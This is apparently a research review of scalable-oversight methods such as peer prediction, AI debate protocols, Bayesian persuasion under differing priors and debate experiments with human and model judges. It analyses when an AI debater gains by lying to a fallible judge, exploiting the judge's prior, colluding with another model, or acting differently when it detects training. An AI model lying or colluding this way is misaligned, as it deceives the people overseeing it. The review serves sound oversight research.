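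Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, questions the use of peers at all. One model's answer never carries more information about another model's answer than about the task itself, and usually carries less. In the proof example from the first section, one model's impression carries 0.193 nats of information about the proof's validity but only 0.066 about the other model's impression. Robertson's mechanism runs one model repeatedly on the same task and on new tasks, and estimates how much information its answers carry about the task from how many runs it takes for an answer to recur. It needs no second model, but the number of runs has no upper limit. The mechanism also doesn't penalize a model for making the same mistake on a task every time, because the model's answers still distinguish one task from another.

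In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues list removing the assumptions of a shared prior and perfect Bayesian reasoning as a question for future research. They also propose a large and varied group to address two other problems, collusion and information that only one model has, but describe these remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions". Another question is how to score predictions that influence what they predict, such as when one model's forecast of another's answer changes that answer. Experts in the experiments were not trained on their own scores, and Qiu and colleagues leave training all three roles together to future work. They also ask how peer prediction compares with debate and with simple measures of consistency. Their paper includes one such comparison, in which a consistency measure had a correlation of 0.15 with correctness and peer prediction had one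 of −0.16, both with a 7B model.

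## Do the guarantees of debate require the two debaters to share a prior?

The main theorems about debate don't assume that the debaters share a prior. They show that the honest side can answer anything its opponent might say, so unlike an agent in peer prediction, it doesn't need beliefs about the other side. The theorems do assume that the judge rules correctly on the simple claims that settle a debate, and that the debaters know how it will rule. If the judge is fallible and the debaters disagree about its mistakes, a debater can gain by lying.

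### An answer to every move

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set up debate as a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements. The paper's authors say researchers must test in each setting whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose A claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. A has to split its count between the two halves of the range, and it claims four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The count of four is right, so B challenges the count of three, and A has to split that one too. After two more challenges, A is left claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. B never has to predict what A will say, because a wrong total always has at least one wrong part for B to challenge. If A's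 counts are all correct, every challenge fails.

In general, let q be the question and H the judge, a fixed procedure that outputs 1 if A has won. A can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

This means A has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ by B, A has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge rules for A. Irving and colleagues use a standard result to show that a fast judge exists for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. With that judge, A can win exactly when the correct answer is yes.

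The guarantee holds "for every reply", so it doesn't require a prior. An honest A is certain to win, whatever B believes or does. If A thinks B is incompetent, it may expect a lie to win too, but a lie can't do better than a certain win, so no belief about B gives A a reason to prefer lying.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs on the final statement. The judge must also be able to check the facts that matter. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

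### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the correct answer is yes, a debater A that follows the protocol must convince the judge with probability at least c > 1/2 against every opponent. If the answer is no, a debater B that follows the protocol must keep any A's probability of convincing the judge to at most s < 1/2. Because both conditions cover all opponents, neither debater needs to know anything about the other's prior.

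Under suitable assumptions, the judge has to consult a human only a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. For example, a person checking a contract drafted by a model would rule on a few sentences. The protocol works only for problems where people could have checked the full reasoning, given enough time.

The theorem represents human judgement as an oracle that answers any question the debaters or the judge put to it. In training, only the judge's questions go to real people. The debaters must predict what a person would say, using what they learned in pre-training or in earlier debates. The theorem therefore assumes that both debaters have the same correct beliefs about the judge. This is close to assuming a shared, calibrated prior, but about the judge's rulings rather than the question under debate.

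*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. Suppose A claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false. A then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. B knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number, which could take any computer far too long.

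In their protocol, B gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. A then picks one claim and says whether B's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces B's estimate. A earns more the further off B's estimate was, if A named the right direction. If one of q claims is false and neither debater can tell which, B can give each claim a 1/q probability of being false. A then gains almost nothing, because it can't find a claim on which B is badly wrong.

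The guarantee for A holds against every possible B. The guarantee for B is weaker, since it ensures only that for each A there is some B that prevents A from gaining by lying. The proof constructs this B by running that particular A many times, and B succeeds only on average over the training questions. B doesn't need to share A's prior, but it does need to adapt to A, so the guarantee would not carry over if B later faced a different opponent.

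A's argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in its subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Errors would have to overturn a quarter of those studies to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 indispensable steps, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised this definition in July 2026 to correct an error in their main theorem.

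The protocol guarantees an honest A a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels into which the argument divides. With ρ at 4 and three levels, this is only 1/256, and B's estimates must be precise enough to keep a liar's payoff below that. A must also be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument. If A has no stable argument of this kind, the protocol rejects its answer even when the answer is correct.

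### Predicting a fallible judge

These theorems show that the honest side has a good strategy, but not that a debater will choose it if its beliefs about the judge lead it to expect another strategy to work better. The following example does not come from the literature.

Suppose A wins with probability 0.5 if it answers honestly. If A lies, B can either name the real flaw in A's answer, which everyone agrees wins for B with probability 0.6, or raise an objection that sounds impressive but misses the flaw. A and the designer think this objection wins with probability 0.3.

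If B shares A's estimates of how likely each objection is to win, B names the flaw. A lie then wins with probability 0.4, so A does better to be honest. But suppose B thinks the showy objection wins with probability 0.7, and A knows this. B now raises the showy objection instead of naming the flaw. A still thinks that objection fails with probability 0.7, so A lies.

Each debater now expects to win with probability 0.7. The game is still zero-sum in its results, because only one of them can win, but the debaters' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.4. Theorems about zero-sum games that rely on shared expectations therefore no longer apply.

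| A's estimate for the showy objection | B's estimate | B's reply to a lie | A's expected chance of winning with a lie | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Names the flaw | 0.4 | Honest |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Showy objection | 0.3 | Honest |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Names the flaw | 0.4 | Honest |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Showy objection | 0.7 | Lies |

If the debaters' estimates are equal, A is honest even if those estimates are wrong. B picks the reply they both think is stronger, so A expects a lie to win with probability at most 0.4. A lies only when B's estimate is above 0.6 and A's is below 0.5, so a disagreement of less than 0.1 is harmless. More generally, if an honest answer wins with probability h and naming the flaw wins with probability f, the debaters' estimates can differ by up to f + h − 1 without giving A a reason to lie. When the judge always recognises the truth, f and h are both 1, and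 no disagreement gives A a reason to lie.

A doesn't have to be certain of B's estimate. If A thinks B will choose the showy objection with probability r, it expects a lie to win with probability 0.4 + 0.3r, which exceeds 0.5 when r is above 1/3. A could therefore lie because it wrongly suspects that B will choose the showy objection, even if the two agree about the judge.

B could have limited A's chance of winning to 0.4 by naming the flaw, which is the best reply under the worst-case theorems. It chooses the other reply because it expects to do better with it. A designer could prevent this failure by training B to choose the reply with the best worst case, but B would first have to know which reply that is.

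### Learning how the judge rules

Repeated training against the actual judge could remove the failure. If the showy objection really wins 30% of the time, B will learn this from its results and switch to naming the flaw. A's lies then win only 40% of the time, so A returns to honesty. If the objection really wins 70% of the time, A's estimate was wrong, and its lies win only 30% of the time until it stops lying. In either case, training brings the debaters' estimates closer together.

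Training helps only if B keeps facing lies. Once A is honest, B gets no practice at refuting lies and may lose if A starts lying again. Irving and colleagues warn of this kind of instability.

The judge in training may also differ from the judge in use. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human rulings and letting it judge most debates. If that model favours showy objections more than people do, B will learn to raise them. If A has learned elsewhere that people dismiss such objections, it has a reason to lie when a person is judging. A model that can tell when it is being trained might also behave differently then to avoid being modified. UK AISI lists the effect of such awareness on debate as an open question.

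Training also can't correct the judge's mistakes. If naming the flaw in A's lie wins only 45% of the time and the showy objection wins 30%, A's lies win at least 55% of the time. Training will then teach A to lie, even though both debaters predict the judge perfectly.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn how the judge rules. In each round, one debater, A, proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer. They know only a set of possible judges, each of which would lead to the correct answer if both debaters argued perfectly. A mistake is a round in which A proposes a wrong answer.

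They show that a natural training objective can fail completely. In their example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and A has two possible arguments. The first establishes the correct answer whatever B replies. With the second, the judge adopts whichever answer B's reply supports. A starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only when it loses. In a quarter of cases, it starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If B's replies happen to support that answer, the judge rules for A every time, so A never changes its answer or its argument.

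B should oppose A, but its objective is to minimise its worst-case losses. In the worst case, A has an unanswerable argument in every round, so B loses every round whatever it does. Every strategy, including always supporting A, is therefore equally good by this measure. Lechner and colleagues instead count only the losses B could have avoided, which they call regret. With this objective, B always opposes A in this example, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

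Even minimising worst-case regret doesn't always work. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, opposed debaters with this objective can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. They conclude that researchers should explore training with cooperating debaters. But this removes the opposition that was supposed to make debate safe. If the two models share a goal that the designer doesn't want, a cooperating B has no incentive to expose a lie.

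Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who doesn't quite fit the debaters' model. Suppose one judge in the assumed set matches the real one except in k rounds that the debaters can't identify, when the real verdict may be the opposite. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each round, k false answers cause about k extra mistakes in the long run. In debate, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d, where d is the number that the best deterministic debaters would make with a perfectly modelled judge. If d is 20, 100 such rounds can therefore lead to some constant times 2,000 mistakes, instead of roughly 100. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

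A simple case shows why errors do so much damage. Suppose the correct answer is the same in every round, and one in four combinations of arguments leads even the expected judge to the wrong verdict. The debaters can't tell which combinations these are, but they can learn the answer from the majority of verdicts. Now suppose the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the first 3k rounds. In those 3k rounds, the chance of a correct verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts give the debaters no information about the answer. They can only guess, and expect to make 1.5k mistakes from k misjudged rounds.

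These results on misjudged rounds apply to cooperating debaters, so they don't depend on conflict between A and B. The k × d lower bound comes from specially constructed sets of judges, and real judges may be easier to learn. But the debaters in these proofs know the full set of possible judges, which is more than a language model knows about the people who will rate it.

### A judge who hears only part of the evidence

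An unbiased judge can also reach the wrong verdict if the debate ends too early. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this with a model that represents the world as a long list of features. The model was inspired by an experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which the judge saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

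In the model, both debaters see the whole world, so they have no priors about it that could differ. Each reveals N features and cannot lie about them. The judge starts from the true probabilities and updates correctly on every feature, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. Each debater wants the judge's final estimate to be close to its own answer. To choose its features well, a debater must know the judge's prior, because that prior determines how far each feature will move the estimate.

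If the answer depends on at most N features, debate leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With just one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible in the worst case, and an average error of 1/2 is possible too. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- Some questions take longer to argue on one side. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, all of them valid, and the judge initially gives each step an independent probability of 1/2 of being valid. If each debater can reveal five facts, the honest one shows five valid steps and its opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge then gives the whole proof a probability of 1 in 32,768 of being valid.
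- Some answers stay uncertain until the last fact comes out. If the question is whether an odd number of features are present, and each is equally likely to be present or absent, the judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until the debaters have revealed them all.
- Some objections take time to answer. A dishonest debater can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the honest one must spend a turn pointing out the solution.

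Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. A has arguments that multiply the odds in its favour by 8, 4 and 2, and B has arguments that multiply the odds in B's favour by 4 and 2. If each can make two arguments and uses its strongest, the final odds are 32 to 8 in A's favour, or a probability of 0.80. All the evidence together would give 64 to 8, or 0.89. Each debater does best to use its strongest arguments whatever the other does, so it needs no beliefs about its opponent. The remaining error comes from the evidence that the two-argument limit leaves out.

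Kovařík and Carey also suggest a test that doesn't require the designer to know the answer. If the debaters' payoffs depend heavily on the order in which they speak, the debate is probably far from the truth. They leave judges with wrong priors to future work.

### Rules for choosing the winner

The designer can also choose a rule that makes the debaters' beliefs matter less. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, assume that the judge can check each argument but doesn't have time to hear them all, and that the side that should win has more valid arguments available. In their example, a politician asks two economists for four historical cases each, to find out whether minimum-wage increases tend to accompany higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 cases that support their side and the other has 8. Both can easily produce four, so the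 politician needs a rule for telling which economist had more cases to choose from.

One rule is to rank all possible submissions at random, announce the ranking, and pick the economist whose submission ranks higher. An economist with more possible submissions is more likely to have the highest-ranked one. If the side that should win has w possible submissions and the other has l, the wrong side wins with probability l/(w + l). If the side that should win can choose any four of 32 cases and the other any four of 8, then w is 35,960 and l is 70, so the politician errs about 0.19% of the time.

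Under this rule, each economist submits the highest-ranked set available. The best choice doesn't depend on the opponent's strategy or on what the opponent has available, so neither economist needs a prior. Heckett and Conitzer assume the politician has a prior over the possible situations, but this rule doesn't use it. The error formula holds in each situation separately, as long as the politician draws the ranking at random.

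A different rule does much better if each economist knows which cases the other can use. The politician highlights a small random selection of submissions for each side, and only these count. For every pair of highlighted submissions, a coin toss decides in advance which one wins. If the weaker side has one highlighted submission and the stronger side has ten, the chance that the one beats all ten is 1 in 1,024. In the minimum-wage example, Heckett and Conitzer prove that a rule of this kind can reduce the error to 0.0035% or less.

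When both sides' options are common knowledge, the error can fall faster than the inverse of any polynomial in w/l as that ratio grows. When each side's options are private, the error falls only in proportion to l/w. Heckett and Conitzer show that no rule can do substantially better in general, because in some games with private information every rule has an error of at least l/(2w). Common knowledge helps because the stronger side must pick a submission that beats everything its opponent might use. If it doesn't know the opponent's options, it has to guess them, so its choice again depends on its beliefs.

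Both rules treat the number of available arguments as a sign of who is right. If a false answer has 10,000 checkable points in its favour and the true answer has 100, the ranking rule picks the false one 99% of the time. The judge must also be able to commit to a rule that looks arbitrary. In the minimum-wage example, the politician would have to decide whether to highlight each of about 129 million possible submissions.

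### Whether the debaters have to agree

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, claims that debate requires the two debaters to agree exactly, but not to have a common prior. The theorems support the claim about priors, but they don't require agreement. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side must be able to win against every opponent, including one that never concedes.

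Agreement between the debaters wouldn't be enough either. In the example of the huge number, both debaters know from the start that the number isn't prime. Debater A still argues that it is, because its reward depends on the judge's verdict. The judge can't see what the debaters believe and has to rely on what they say.

The claim comes from the way Nayebi fits debate into a general model of agents that exchange messages until their expectations are close. The model leaves out the judge, on whom debate's guarantees depend, and instead requires the agents' expectations to converge. Nayebi represents debate as the case where those expectations must match exactly, which is too strict for the later protocols. Doubly-efficient debate allows the honest side to lose some of the time when human judgement is noisy, and prover-estimator debate allows wrong answers to a small share of questions.

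Nayebi also observes that debate needs the human oracle to be correct and unbiased. This more accurately describes what the theorems assume instead of a common prior.

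## What happens when the judge starts from different beliefs than the debaters?

A debater needs to predict how its evidence will change the judge's beliefs, which depends on the judge's prior. A debater that knows this prior can adjust to a judge who disagrees with it, but if it is wrong about the prior, evidence designed to persuade may have no effect. Such mistakes matter less when debaters compete, because a debater that can prove its case wins whatever the judge first believed. In experiments, people became more accurate after a debate regardless of what they had believed beforehand, but language models instructed to hold a false belief often did not.

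### A prosecutor who misjudges the judge

In Bayesian persuasion, a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender discloses information to a receiver, who then acts on it. Before learning the facts, the sender commits to a rule that determines what the receiver will see in each case. The receiver knows the rule and updates her beliefs based on what she sees. In the standard version, the two share a prior.

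In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts if her posterior is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. An incriminating report then has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the judge's posterior after it is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that half of those she convicts are innocent.

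The judge gains nothing from this investigation, because her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) finds that a person also gains nothing from an AI system's advice on many independent yes-or-no questions when the system's goal is to get the person to answer "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are correlated, the person can do better than by guessing from the prior, but gets at most 1.5 times as many right.

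If the judge's prior is 0.2 but the prosecutor still designs the investigation for 0.3, the judge's posterior after an incriminating report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 3/7) = 0.37, so she acquits. The conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. A prior of 0.29 would have the same effect, because an incriminating report brings a judge who starts at 0.3 only just to the threshold for conviction. This variation and the later calculations about courts, drug companies and sellers are illustrations and do not come from the literature.

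Most of this loss comes from the prosecutor's mistake about the judge's prior rather than from the disagreement itself. If the prosecutor knew that the judge starts at 0.2, he would incriminate only a quarter of the innocent. An incriminating report would then raise her probability of guilt to 0.5, enough for her to convict. The prosecutor, who still thinks 30% of defendants are guilty, would expect a conviction rate of 47.5%.

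Alonso and Câmara (2016) analysed persuasion between parties with different priors. If the parties agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if a defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, the evidence multiplies each party's odds of guilt by the same factor. A persuader who knows both priors can therefore calculate the judge's posterior from their own posterior.

Different priors also give a debater a new reason to show or withhold evidence. Suppose a debater wants to raise the judge's probability that its side is right. Under a common prior, it expects showing evidence to leave that probability unchanged on average. But if the debater's own probability is 0.3 and the judge's is 0.2, the debater expects a test that is right 80% of the time to raise the judge's probability to 0.23 on average. If the judge starts at 0.4, the debater expects the same test to lower her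 probability to 0.36. The debater expects evidence to bring the judge closer to its own view, so it shows evidence to a judge who is more sceptical than it is and withholds evidence from one who is more favourable.

*Information Validates the Prior* (2020) proves a general version of this for certain kinds of evidence and pairs of priors. It also summarises Alonso and Câmara's result for senders that dislike gambling on the judge's estimate. Such a sender can't gain from persuasion under a common prior, but generally can when priors differ and there are at least three possible states.

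### Keeping the judge's prior secret

*Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Kosterina in which the sender knows its own prior but only a set of possible priors for the receiver. The sender evaluates each rule by the least favourable prior in that set. In the court example, a prosecutor who knows only that the judge's prior lies between 0.2 and 0.4 would plan for 0.2 and incriminate only a quarter of the innocent. The judge then benefits from keeping her prior secret. If it is 0.3, and 30% of defendants are guilty, her verdicts are right 82.5% of the time, compared with 70% if the prosecutor knew her prior.

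A judge's prior may not stay secret if she faces the same sender repeatedly. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies a sender that knows neither the judge's prior nor how strongly she reacts to evidence. When there are only two possible reports, the sender only needs to know the highest rate at which it can incriminate innocent defendants and still get her to convict, which it can learn from her verdicts.

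For example, a judge with a prior of 0.3 who updates only half as far as Bayes' rule requires will tolerate a rate of 18%, and so will a judge with a prior of 0.155 who updates correctly. The sender doesn't need to tell them apart. A model trained on a judge's verdicts could find her limit in the same way. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a similar learning problem in which the receiver also has evidence the sender can't see.

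### A second side with the same evidence

A second informed side limits how far the first can mislead the judge. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can promote disclosure. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) also cites a later result by Li and Rong that senders with opposing preferences may disclose everything.

The argument is simplest if both sides already hold the evidence, can withhold it but not forge it, and can show it without effort or expense. Each piece favours either the prosecution or the defence, and the side it favours shows it. The judge therefore sees everything and reaches the same posterior as if she had gathered the evidence herself.

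The debaters don't need to know the judge's prior to predict which way a piece of evidence will move her. Evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent raises any judge's probability of guilt, unless she was already certain. But everyone must agree on whether each piece of evidence favors guilt or innocence, and the answer must not depend on what else the judge has seen.

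When only one side is informed, the judge has to interpret its silence, and her interpretation depends on her prior. Suppose the prosecutor has a 50% chance of holding a conclusive test result, and shows it only if it proves guilt. When he shows nothing, a judge with a prior of 0.3 puts the probability of guilt at 0.18 and acquits. A judge with a prior of 0.7 puts it at 0.54 and convicts, even though the prosecutor may be hiding a test that clears the defendant. A defence lawyer who had that test would have shown it.

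If evidence is costly to present, the sides again need to know the judge's prior. The four-to-one evidence raises a judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.63, which is enough to convict, but from 0.1 to only 0.31. A prosecutor who wrongly thinks the judge starts at 0.1 won't pay to present evidence that would have won the case. A limit on the length of a debate creates a similar problem, as in Kovařík and Carey's model.

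These figures also show that two judges who see all the evidence can still reach opposite verdicts if that evidence isn't conclusive. Conclusive evidence leads every judge to the truth.

### Competing AI developers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies Bayesian persuasion to a user, Alice, who consults several AI models. Each model's developer wants to influence her decision and may not share her goals. The paper assumes only that some weighted average of the developers' utilities is within ε of Alice's utility, up to a constant. For example, a doctor might consult several medical models, each sponsored by the maker of a different drug. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug, and the sales motives cancel out in the average.

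Suppose a fully cooperative model could lead Alice to the best decision that all the available information allows. Collina and colleagues prove that, in every Nash equilibrium among the developers, her expected utility is then at most 2ε below what that model would give her.

The reason is that Alice would make the best decision if any one developer switched to the cooperative model's behaviour. In equilibrium no developer gains from switching, and the outcome is the same whichever one switches, so the weighted average of their utilities wouldn't rise. This average is close to Alice's utility, so she can't have much to gain from the switch either.

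The theorem assumes a commonly known prior over what Alice observes, what the models observe and the state of the world. The averaging step relies on this assumption because it adds up the developers' expectations as if they all came from one distribution.

Suppose two drug companies each have a model, and each must decide how its model will behave before anyone knows which company's drug is better for a given patient. The models will have this information later. Each company values a correct prescription at 1 and a prescription for its own drug at 3, so the average of the companies' utilities equals the doctor's utility plus a constant. Both companies think the drugs are equally likely to be better, but each is sure that the doctor leans towards its own drug and will prescribe it unless she learns more.

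Each company expects 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 if its model says nothing and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 if its model reveals the better drug. Both models therefore say nothing, and the doctor follows her initial leaning. Each company expects to make the sale, although only one can. If both knew which way she leaned, the company she leaned away from would have its model reveal the better drug, and the theorem's guarantee would hold.

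Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in this example. Collina and colleagues explain that when two models both reveal everything, neither can change what the user learns by withholding something. But the companies' disagreement adds a bad equilibrium, so the guarantee no longer holds for every equilibrium.

Collina and colleagues still assume a common prior in another version, where Alice evaluates every model and then uses only the best one. That theorem drops their other assumptions about how information is distributed. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), where a receiver also picks one of several senders, assumes a common prior too.

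*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with many users, slightly weakens the requirement. For each provider, a user must know how her own information and that provider's information relate to the truth, but not how different providers' information is related.

### Committing to a standard of proof

Teja and colleagues let the receiver commit to a decision rule before the senders choose what to disclose. In their model, the senders are two sellers who each know whether their own product is good. The receiver is a buyer who can buy from either seller or neither, and she loses as much from a bad product as she gains from a good one.

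If she buys whichever product looks best, the sellers may have reason to exaggerate. Suppose each product is good with probability 0.4, independently of the other, and she tosses a coin when both look equally good. If both sellers are honest, each makes a sale 32% of the time. If one seller also praises two-thirds of its bad products, the products it praises still look worth buying, and it makes a sale 48% of the time.

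Teja and colleagues state that "for any prior" the buyer can choose a rule that makes honesty an equilibrium and maximises her payoff. Here "any prior" means any prior that the buyer and sellers share, because the sellers predict her decisions using the same distribution she uses to interpret their reports.

In this simple model, however, one suitable rule doesn't use the prior. The buyer announces that she will buy only a product whose seller has proved it good, and will toss a coin if both sellers have done so. If a seller praises even a few bad products, its praise no longer proves that a product is good. Honesty is therefore best for the sellers, whatever they believe about each other, as long as nobody rules out any combination of good and bad products in advance. The buyer must be able to keep to the rule, since it may require her to refuse a product that is probably good.

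The same commitment would help the judge. If she convicts only on proof of guilt, the prosecutor can't do better than a perfect investigation, whether her prior is 0.2 or 0.3. When conclusive proof isn't available, she could announce that she will convict only if an incriminating report is, say, at least ten times as likely when the defendant is guilty as when he is innocent. The prosecutor could then get at most a tenth of innocent defendants convicted, whatever anyone's prior.

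### Sources whose priors the judge doesn't know

A judge who hears opinions instead of evidence needs to know something about the debaters' priors. In *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, Sethi and Yildiz (2016) study people who learn from one another's opinions without knowing one another's priors, which they call perspectives. A person's opinion combines their evidence with their prior, and a listener who doesn't know the prior can't fully separate the two.

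Suppose a source's prior for some quantity has mean μ and variance 1, and its evidence is the true value plus noise with variance σ². For a listener whose uncertainty about μ has variance v, hearing the opinion is as informative as seeing evidence with a noise variance of

σ² + σ⁴v.

For example, a well-informed source with σ² = 0.5 and v = 4 has a total of 1.5. A less informed source with σ² = 1, whose perspective the listener knows, has a total of 1, so the listener learns more from it. Hearing a source's opinions also teaches listeners about its perspective, which makes that source more useful next time. Sethi and Yildiz show that people may therefore keep listening to familiar sources and ignore better-informed ones. A judge might likewise favor a familiar model over a better-informed one, unless the debaters show evidence that she can assess herself.

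### Experiments with judges' beliefs

Two recent experiments compare judges who held different beliefs before a debate. Both also compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is right about half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Before and after hearing from AI advisers, the participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Another 448 used consultancy.

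In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) first asked people to choose between two opposing general statements about a technology, for example that supersonic aircraft have existed or that they never have. They then judged a more specific claim, before and after reading one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers didn't tell the debaters what the judges believed. The researchers also ran a similar experiment with language models as judges, and used instructions to give each model a true or a false general belief.

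The table gives the percentage of correct judgements on the specific claims.

| Judges | Belief beforehand | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | True | 61.7 → 70.2 | 60.4 → 58.3 |
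| People (Carro and colleagues) | False | 20.0 → 44.4 | 37.5 → 34.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | True, by instruction | 91.4 → 93.4 | 92 → 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | False, by instruction | 13.1 → 8.1 | 11 → 21 |

In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues emphasise debate's advantage in accuracy over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The paper gives inconsistent p-values for the sceptics' result, 0.2 in the text and below 0.01 in a figure caption.

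The study is a weak test of differing priors because the two groups were almost equally accurate on the specific claims beforehand. The judges' initial confidence is a closer proxy for the strength of their priors. Of the judges who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence and 33% of those with high confidence.

Carro and colleagues' groups differed much more. Debate more than doubled the accuracy of people with a false general belief, but their accuracy stayed below 50%. This group had only 45 members, and its low starting accuracy left plenty of room for improvement. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. That increase was statistically significant, but the change within each group was not.

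The results varied by model. When instructed to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Instructed beliefs are poor substitutes for real priors. Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before any debate, so the instruction made it argue against its own knowledge. The judges were also told to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how models handle conflicting instructions.

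Using several judges could make the verdict depend less on one judge's prior. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of three people, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among copies of one model worked less well. In panels of seven, judges with a true general belief who were in the minority after the debate gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while minority judges with a false belief adopted it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with varied personas, the first group gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and the second adopted it 27.8% of the time.

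Neither study varied what the debaters knew about the judge's beliefs, so neither tested the prosecutor's problem. Researchers could test it by giving some debaters the wrong figure for their judge's prior.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested differences in ability, not priors. A stronger model solved programming or abstract-reasoning problems and defended its solution, while a critic told a weaker judge whether it agreed. In three of five model pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only the solver, as measured by macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally. The critic had no clear effect in the other two pairings. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims itself, but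 Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

One of their results does concern the judge's initial leaning. Two of the three judges that benefited improved mainly by rejecting more wrong solutions. The third, Claude Opus 4.5, had leaned towards rejecting solutions before it saw any arguments, and it improved mainly by accepting more correct ones.

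## Can agents with different priors reach agreement by exchanging estimates?

Two agents that share a prior and honestly exchange estimates will end up agreeing. If their priors differ, they can still disagree after they have nothing new to tell each other. A record of past outcomes can replace the shared prior, but only if someone eventually checks the answers. In every case, the agents can agree on a wrong estimate.

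### Aumann's theorem

In 1976, Aumann proved that if two agents have a common prior and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Neither agent has to know what evidence the other has seen.

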